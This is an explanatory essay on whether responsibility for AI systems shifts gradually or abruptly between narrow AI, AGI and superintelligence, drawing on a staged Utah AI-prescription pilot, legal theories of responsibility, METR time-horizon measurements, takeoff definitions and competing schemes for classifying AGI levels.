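# Whether responsibility changes gradually or abruptly between narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

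## The three tiers and the kinds of responsibility

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often sort systems into three tiers. Narrow AI can do one kind of task, or a few. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would greatly exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains. Some laws, contracts and ethical proposals attach different duties, liabilities or moral standing to different tiers. They do so on the view that as systems become more capable, people must answer for more, or someone new must answer. That view leaves open whether responsibility changes gradually as systems improve or abruptly when a system enters a new tier.

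### A staged scheme in Utah

Responsibility can change in steps even within a single tier, as it does in a small pilot in Utah. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year trial there of an AI system that issues first prescriptions for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system chooses from a preapproved set of topical treatments. It cannot devise its own treatments or offer oral drugs, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

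ABC News, in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), reported three stages of supervision. For the first 100 patients, two licensed physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or that the system referred to a human. Excluding those flagged cases, physician reviews per prescription fall from two to one to a tenth.

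The software does not have to improve to move through this sequence. Nolla moves up a stage when physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time, no serious adverse event has occurred and the state has given written approval. The 95% figure is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which something is said to change. But the company says the system had passed it before the pilot began, with clinicians agreeing with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. As regulators gather evidence, the same software could therefore go from needing two physicians' advance approval for the last patient of the first stage to needing none for the first patient of the second.

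The steps can also be reversed. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a severe adverse event or critical failure pauses the autonomous pathway and restores physician review of every case. The office has also changed when review can end. In an older pilot, the company Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Advance review could originally end after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately. The amendment changed the count but not the software. A responsibility threshold is a point at which who is responsible, or for how much, changes. It can therefore occur where the system's ability stays the same.

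### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Nolla's system is narrow AI on any definition. In *Exploring the Nuances of Designing (with/for) Artificial Intelligence*, Stoimenova and Price (2020) describe a narrow system as one that can only perform tasks within a specific field. They count even a self-driving car as several narrow systems working together. A narrow system may still far outperform people at the one thing it does.

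AGI is harder to define, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes that experts have not agreed on what should qualify. One definition, which Stoimenova and Price take from the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, covers systems that match or exceed human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. Read literally, this has no upper limit, so every superintelligence would also be an AGI. More commonly, AGI means a system roughly equal to people, and superintelligence means one far beyond them. Some definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with individual people, while others, including the one that Stoimenova and Price draw from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, compare it with the combined abilities of human experts.

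These definitions concern what a system can do. Some writers use "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI, but the philosopher John Searle used it to mean a machine that really has a mind. The difference is important here because a system might match people at every task without anyone knowing whether it is conscious, and some philosophers think consciousness matters to moral responsibility.

The three-part division has no clear first author. Stoimenova and Price took it from Christopher Noessel's *Designing Agentive Technology* (2017), a book for designers, and added definitions from Bostrom and his co-authors. They presented the tiers as successive stages of development, but said the second and third might never arrive. The scheme has since spread widely. TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* (2022) acknowledges that it turns up in many discussions but dismisses it as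 "providing nothing of real value". That criticism is probably fair if the scheme is used to explain how AI systems work, but the scheme still matters to responsibility because people write rules and contracts in its terms.

The strongest public systems of late 2026, among them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, no longer fit the description of narrow AI. They work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Yet Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November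 2026) that its model scored 41.3% on a test made of real freelance projects, so its work fell short of a human professional's on most of them. Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on the definition.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "intelligent". *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four meanings of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", adapting a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. To see how they differ, suppose a patient in the Utah pilot is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic on the pilot's list, but doesn't mention the allergy on the questionnaire. The system prescribes the drug, and the patient has a severe reaction.

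An actor is *causally* responsible if it was a cause of what happened, even if it was not the only or main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest testing this by asking whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The patient's omission meets this test, since the remaining conditions would not have produced the reaction without it. So do the system's choice of drug and the company's decision to rely on a questionnaire. A machine or a storm can be responsible in this sense. On this account, causal responsibility has no degrees.

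*Role* responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that go with a position. Nolla's system has the task of assessing the skin and choosing a treatment, but only people and institutions have duties. The steps in the Utah scheme mainly assign role responsibility. In the first stage a physician must approve each prescription, and in the third a physician must check a sample. Porter and colleagues hold that a fair assignment of such a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with the person's other duties. A rule that required a physician who sees one case in ten to catch the errors in the other nine would not be achievable.

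Legal *liability* means exposure to punishment or a claim for compensation, and it arises only after harm has occurred. Criminal liability generally requires a prohibited act done intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, the usual civil claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Strict liability, which applies to defective products, requires no proof of fault, and other rules make employers liable for their employees' conduct.

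In Utah, much of the liability stays the same through all three stages. Every prescription goes out under an overseeing physician's licence. Patients keep their ordinary legal remedies, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. How a court would apply these rules remains uncertain. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Commenting on the Doctronic pilot in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, thought it unclear whether the company behind the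 AI would bear the same responsibility. Courts had not settled the point, mostly because no one had yet brought a case that raised it.

*Moral* responsibility has two parts, attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone who caused it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. To be accountable for it, and so deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care people expect of one another. If the questionnaire had listed the allergy, a first-stage physician who approved the prescription without reading the file would meet all these conditions. A third-stage physician whose monthly sample missed the case would not, because they had no chance to intervene. Here, unlike with causation, Porter and colleagues accept that responsibility is often a matter of degree and that one person may bear only part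 of the fault.

The senses of responsibility depend on one another, so an abrupt change in one can carry over into another. In Porter and colleagues' account, an actor can be liable or morally responsible for an outcome only if it helped to cause it, and liability also requires a legal duty. None of these conditions is enough by itself. When the first stage of the Utah pilot ends, the physicians lose the duty to approve prescriptions in advance and the power to stop a bad one. Prescriptions issued after that can't lead to a claim or blame for careless approval, because no physician approves them. The physicians' control drops suddenly because people changed the supervision, regardless of what the machine was doing.

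### Who can bear responsibility

Porter and colleagues recognise three kinds of actor: individual people, institutions and AI systems. For a system in public use the list is longer, starting with the users. In Utah these are the patient, who supplies the answers and photographs, and the supervising physician, who is more exposed to liability. Porter and colleagues warn that a clinician at the end of a long chain of design decisions can become a "liability sink", bearing the legal consequences of other people's errors because the nearest human is the easiest to sue. They give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber.

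The deploying organisation, which offers the system to the public, comes next. The Utah agreement makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining its activities under the pilot. The developer, which builds the system or its underlying model, may be the same company or a distant supplier. If they are different companies, the developer may know most about how the system fails, while the deployer may know most about whom it will affect.

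The state also bears some responsibility, which it is careful to limit. Utah's office must audit the pilots and may end an agreement at any time, but under its agreement with Nolla, permission is not endorsement. The permission covers only state law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's report whether the acne system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed Food and Drug Administration review before the pilot started. The state and federal governments may therefore set different limits on the same software.

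The last candidate is the machine, to which Porter and colleagues assign only causal responsibility and tasks. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and most philosophers deny that one is a moral agent. Some cite its lack of sentience or consciousness, others its lack of understanding or of the capacity to act for reasons of its own. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. That claim depends on what such systems are like, and it would be harder to defend for a much more capable system than for one that prescribes acne treatment.

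### The question

As AI moves from one tier to the next, four things may change abruptly or gradually: what systems can do, what effects they have, the facts that make someone responsible (chiefly control, foresight and the capacity to act for reasons), and the responsibility that law and institutions assign. An abrupt change in one need not bring an abrupt change in the others. For example, Utah changed assigned duties in steps, while the system's ability could stay the same. Ability could also jump without any change in the law.

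The difference matters to anyone who has to decide when duties should begin. A legislator who ties a duty to the arrival of AGI assumes that something relevant to responsibility changes at that point. If human control and foresight decline slowly, the duty will miss systems just below that threshold, which may be nearly as dangerous as those just above it. But if control and foresight are lost within a few months, a duty that increases in small steps may come too late to prevent harm. Utah's office combines the two methods. It requires more evidence when a possible error would be more severe or harder to undo, while supervision changes in steps, "on evidence, not on schedule". That works for acne partly because a bad prescription is usually reversible and the state can restore full review the next day. Neither condition is certain to hold for far more capable systems.

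## What makes a change gradual or discontinuous

Whether a change counts as abrupt depends on what one compares it with. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, the legal scholar Adam Kolber (2016) calls the relation between two quantities smooth when a gradual change in the first causes a gradual change in the second, as when turning a dimmer switch slowly brightens a light. The relation is bumpy when a gradual change in the first sometimes has no effect on the second and sometimes has a dramatic one. An ordinary light switch is an example, since it can move through part of its arc with no result before the light comes on at full strength.

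Legal rules can be smooth or bumpy in the same way. Under a smooth rule, a small change in the facts makes a small change in the outcome, while under a bumpy rule it makes either no change or a large one. A fine of $10 for each mile per hour above the speed limit is fairly smooth. A flat fine of $100 is bumpy, since a driver one mile per hour over the limit pays as much as one forty over. Replacing the limit with a vaguer standard, such as "an unsafe speed", would not make the flat fine smooth, because a driver would still pay all of it or nothing. A duty that begins when an AI system becomes "dangerously capable" is bumpy for the same reason, even though it contains no number.

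### Where a jump can occur

The responsibility that law assigns for an AI system is usually related to the grounds of responsibility, chiefly control and foresight. People's control and foresight depend partly on what effects the system has and how fast it has them. Those effects depend on the system's capability, which depends on the computation, data and research effort used to build it. Capability, effects, control and foresight, and legal responsibility can each jump even when the factor before it changes smoothly. For example, capability would jump if a developer used slightly more computation than before and the new model could do far more than the old one.

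An AI system's effects can jump because its developer decides to release it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and social change. If a company improves a model steadily for a year but uses it only internally, the public encounters the whole year's progress on the day of release.

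Effects may also depend on whether work reaches a minimum standard. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), newer models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", yet METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The work had improved while its practical value stayed near zero, but a little more improvement could quickly make it useful.

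Conversely, capability could jump while its effects change more mildly. Writers on superintelligence call the transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence a hard takeoff if it takes minutes, hours or days, and a soft takeoff if it takes many months or years. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that these terms describe how fast the systems' intelligence changes, not how fast the world changes. Sarma argues that a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less, because more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. That conclusion assumes that designers have aligned the systems with human values, but the distinction between intelligence and its effects does not depend on that assumption.

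An operator can lose control of an AI system even when the system's effects change only slightly. Suppose an operator needs 45 seconds to notice and stop a faulty payment by an AI agent. If the agent takes 60 seconds to complete a payment, the operator can stop every faulty one. This is still true of a later version that takes 52 seconds. When the next version takes 44 seconds, the operator can't stop any faulty payments, even though payments are no larger and go wrong no more often.

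Assigned responsibility can change abruptly even when the grounds for it barely differ. In one of Kolber's examples, a defendant who used force in reasonable self-defence goes free, while another who fell just short of being reasonable may spend several years in prison, though the two are almost equally culpable. Some American jurisdictions lengthen the sentence for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school, by as much as ten years in Arkansas. The increase is the same at 100 feet as at 900 feet, but there is none at 1,001 feet.

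What people know about a system can also jump while the system stays the same. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models after changing its test tasks, but the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, made a larger revision, raising the models' horizons by 28–47% after accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks.

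The grounds of responsibility can change abruptly because of a discovery, even when the model's capability stays the same. A developer's first test for a dangerous skill could reveal that the model had it all along. The developer would have the same control over the model as before, but it could now foresee misuse that it previously had no particular reason to expect. It might therefore deserve blame for harm that earlier would have been an accident.

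### Jumps, steep rises and changes of slope

A quantity that jumps skips the values in between. If it rises steeply but continuously, it passes through all of them, though perhaps too quickly for anyone to act. If only its slope changes, it continues from the same value at a new rate.

In the strictest sense, AI capability always rises discontinuously, because developers release models one at a time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI capability rising in discrete steps, but treats continuous models as adequate for most purposes when the steps are brief. In practice, people use "discontinuity" to mean a step much larger than usual.

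Several small changes can combine into a steep rise in harm without a jump. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, illustrate this with an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of factors, such as a system's autonomy and its access to outside tools. In the function's standard form, sums of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 give scores of about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Most of the increase comes in the middle two steps, but the curve is continuous. The score is an illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat it as a probability of disaster. They also note that smooth progress can be a problem if capability grows faster than people's capacity to control it, although a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate.

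The growth rate of time horizons has already changed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps in 2025's progress. A change in growth rate does little harm to a forecast at first. But after a year, a horizon that doubles every 135 days has grown 6.5-fold, while a forecaster using the older 210-day rate would have expected only 3.3-fold growth.

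With few data points, a jump and a change of slope can be hard to tell apart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had recently advanced at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and thought the data also fitted a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone. Outsiders cannot easily determine which description is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

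### Inputs and calendar time

The same progress can be gradual when measured against one variable and abrupt when measured against another. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on this difference. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps if inputs such as computation and research effort increase relatively gradually. It does not assume that progress will be gradual over calendar time. It treats it as plausible that AI systems will automate research, which would produce more and better AI systems to automate more research.

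A simple example shows how both assumptions could be true. Suppose capability rises by one unit whenever inputs rise tenfold. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about 20 months. If automated research delivered an equivalent rise in two months, capability would still gain one unit. The curve of capability against inputs would stay the same, but the curve against time would become ten times as steep.

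Continuity relative to inputs lets a developer test a model at one scale, correct what went wrong and prepare for the next few scales without planning for arbitrarily capable systems. This only works if the developer stops to test before adding more inputs. Legislators and courts, however, are limited by calendar time, so a parliament might have no time to pass a law even if a company has many chances to test. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is rough, and when stating it they give no figure for how large a "large" jump is.

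The choice of axis matters in moral arguments too. Kolber imagines two equally reckless drunk drivers, one of whom gets home safely while the other kills a skateboarder. If blame depended only on recklessness, any difference in their blame would be a jump. But people who blame the second driver more usually think that harm counts too. They would blame the driver less for hitting a dog, and less still for hitting a street sign. Once harm has its own axis, blame varies smoothly. A claim that responsibility jumps at AGI may likewise leave out another change that happened at the same time, such as the loss of a human veto.

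### Measuring the size of a jump

The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If scores on a test had been rising by two points a year and a new system scores 20 points above the trend, the jump is ten years. The result depends heavily on the earlier rate. An eightfold rise in time horizon is worth about 21 months of progress if horizons had been doubling every 210 days, but less than 11 months if they had been doubling every 3.6 months. The measure is therefore useful for judging how far an advance departed from expectations, but not very useful for judging how much warning people had.

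The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently, so even a slow takeoff would be a drastic change. It counts as slow because people would live through several years of obviously extraordinary growth before the fastest phase.

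Sarma and colleagues compare Christiano's test with Nick Bostrom's definition, which uses clock time, and note that the two can classify the same takeoff differently if the gains happen inside laboratories before deployment. For example, AI might reach superintelligence within days, while companies take several years to spread its uses through the economy. That takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition but could be slow by Christiano's. For the question of responsibility, it would be a jump in capability followed by a gradual change in effects.

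Capability also has no agreed units, a problem that economic output mostly avoids. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling a new model a big leap requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI capability does this. Stretching or compressing a scale can make a continuous curve steeper or gentler, but it cannot put a gap in it. Most disputes about jumps are about steepness, so they depend on the choice of scale.

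A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon can be much harder to achieve from one starting point than from another, even though horizons are measured in minutes and hours and so look more like a physical unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The paper did not challenge the finding that horizons have grown exponentially.

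### A duty that begins at eight hours

To estimate a time horizon, METR first has skilled people attempt its tasks, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes an average of the successful attempts as the task's length, t. It then fits a curve to each model's probability of success, p, which in Nguyen and Fithian's notation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

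Here α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

The horizon is an average over tasks, so a model that reaches a given length can still fail some tasks of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since most work is messier than the tests and depends on knowledge a newcomer lacks.

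*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time for horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year and about 1.8-fold in a quarter.

Suppose a law requires outside safety tests for any model with a horizon of eight hours or more, and the best model has a horizon of one hour. Reaching the threshold takes three doublings, or 10.8 months. A regulator who checks once a year finds one hour at the first check and ten hours at the second. The duty to test seems to arrive suddenly, though the horizon grew by a steady 21% a month. Quarterly checks would have found 1.8, 3.2 and 5.7 hours before the threshold, and 10.1 hours after it. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about forecasting in general, arguing that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions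 if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

Replacing the threshold with a smooth rule would not solve this. If required testing rose in proportion to the horizon but the regulator updated the figure only once a year, developers would face a tenfold increase overnight.

Real horizons passed eight hours in early 2026, probably between two releases. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced about eight hours. But the 95% confidence interval for the second model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been anything from almost none to thirteenfold. A regulator could not have told from these figures whether capability had jumped, or even whether the duty had begun.

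An earlier warning mark would help the regulator. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a mark at four hours gives 3.6 months' notice of the eight-hour threshold, and a mark at two hours gives 7.2 months. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time fairly reliable, since it moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less reliable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's estimates were too low by that much, a model measured at four hours would really be at 9.2, already past the threshold. A mark at two hours would still give the regulator nearly three months.

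## Whether AGI and superintelligence are points on a single scale

A law can at least set a threshold on a time horizon, because it is a single number. A tier describes a system's abilities as a whole, and those abilities improve at different rates. To place a system in a tier, someone has to choose which abilities count, which people to compare the system with and how to combine the results. Changing any of these choices can move the system to a different tier.

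### A grid of breadth and depth

The best-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Performance has five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Generality has two values, narrow and general.

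On this grid, a system moves from narrow AI to AGI by handling a wider range of tasks, and from AGI to superintelligence by performing those tasks better, so the three tiers do not lie on a single line. A narrow system can also have a higher performance rating than a general one. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as Superhuman Narrow AI, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as only Emerging AGI. They thought the next level, Competent AGI, came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

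Morris and colleagues assign a general system the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, but they don't specify what share of tasks that is. They expected it to be very high, though probably below 100%. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and a system performs at the Competent level on 176 of them, or 88%. The system is a Competent AGI if the threshold is 85%, but still Emerging if the threshold is 90%. In the second case, reaching the Competent level on four more tasks would change its classification. The rule is bumpy in Kolber's sense wherever the threshold is set.

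In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality instead of two. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they based the levels on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. With five levels, no single step separates narrow AI from AGI unless someone picks one as the boundary.

The DeepMind scheme has a separate scale for autonomy, on which AI can be a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, or a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose which level to use. Utah's regulators made such a choice when they let the same acne software work with less supervision. A person stays in charge of each decision when a very capable AGI only gives advice on request, but not when a simple narrow system runs unattended.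 Because responsibility depends partly on control, who is responsible for what a system does may depend more on its autonomy than on its tier.

### One score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts AGI at the top of a percentage scale. It defines AGI as AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The scale covers ten abilities, each worth ten points, and draws them from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The abilities are mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, speed, vision, hearing, working memory, long-term memory storage, and long-term memory retrieval.

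GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points out of ten for reasoning, three for speed and none for storing new long-term memories. The scale makes progress towards AGI look gradual, but it can't measure superintelligence, because each ability is capped at ten points. A later model that proved famous theorems couldn't score higher in mathematics than GPT-5.

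Adding up the points also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Someone who could form no new lasting memories would struggle in most jobs, however good their mathematics. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and replaces the plain average with a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

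Here s₁ to sₙ are the system's scores on n abilities, and the exponent p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The coherence-based measure is the average of AGIₚ over p from −1 to 1.

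Suppose two systems take tests of two abilities. One scores 60 on both, while the other scores 100 and 20.

| Method | Even system (60, 60) | Uneven system (100, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (p = 1) | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 60 | 44.7 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 60 | 33.3 |
| Coherence-based measure | 60 | 45.4 |

If a law set its threshold at 50, the uneven system would pass on the plain average and fail on every other method.

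On the coherence-based measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. The choice of measure also affects how abrupt progress appears. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose score for long-term memory storage rises from 0 to 30% with nothing else changed. The plain average would rise by three points. Based on Hendrycks and colleagues' published scores, the coherence-based measure would rise by about 30 points, to roughly 54%. Raising the memory score from 0 to just 1% would take it to about 36%. Such a near-jump in the score would not have to mean a jump in what the system could do.

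Part of the effect comes from how Fourati handles scores of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean undefined, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times larger would double GPT-5's geometric mean, from 16% to about 32%, even though it would still be close to zero. Fourati supports the 24% figure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. The comparison for GPT-4 uses a different test, so the agreement is weak evidence. The argument for penalising severe weaknesses is more convincing than the exact figure.

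*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a threshold for every family of abilities at each level and counts only a system's worst result within each family, so strengths cannot offset weaknesses. A system could improve for years at everything except memory without changing level, then move up as soon as its memory passed the threshold.

### Profiles instead of totals

DeepMind's more recent scheme doesn't combine results into a single score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample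 of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system outperformed.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle in some real situations. One above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. One at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They do not turn these profiles into tiers, and anyone who did would again have to decide how to treat a weakness. If AGI required a score above the median in every faculty, a system at the 49th percentile in attention and the 99th in everything else would not qualify. They also consider existing tests inadequate for producing reliable profiles, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

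A profile can also show how uneven a system is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure jaggedness, which is unevenness relative to people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. They limit the result, z, to between −3 and 3, so that extreme scores don't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results over N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

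J = √((1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²)

Their example uses two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, or 1.02 standard deviations below the average. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between these results, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tasks, scoring 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages. Its index fell to 0.91 because it improved more on ARC-AGI-1, where its predecessor was weak, than on AIME 2025.

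Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. The index measures unevenness, not ability, so a system scores 0 whether it is equally bad or equally excellent at everything. The limit of 3 can also hide unevenness in very capable systems. A model 4 standard deviations above people at visual reasoning and 12 above them at mathematics would score 3 on both, giving an index of 0.

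If abilities rose and fell together, one number would still describe a system fairly well. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested whether a single component could account for differences between AI models on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. One component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. In people, one component usually explains 40–60%.

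The evidence for the decline is tentative, since the earlier group had eight models and the later one only four. Later models also tend to be better at everything, which makes their abilities look more unified than they are. Still, the results fit the idea that a single scale described AI systems better in 2023 than it does now.

### A continuum with a theoretical end

In principle, both AGI and superintelligence can lie on one scale. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, place them on a continuum of intelligence based on the Legg-Hutter score, which two of its authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised in 2007. The score measures how well an agent, π, performs across every task that a computer could in theory simulate:

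Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all such environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and plans accordingly, is at the top of the continuum because no agent can score higher. Real programs can only approximate AIXI and the score, because neither can be computed exactly.

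Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. At a minimum, it would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The date is important because people can do more with better tools. Without it, the experts could in theory meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and having it do the work.

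Under the 2023 levels, by contrast, a superintelligence only has to outperform individual people. A system better than any single scientist but worse than a whole research field would be superintelligent under that definition, but would fall between AGI and superintelligence under the 2026 one. Genewein and colleagues also allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so its tier could depend on how many copies a company runs as well as how good the model is.

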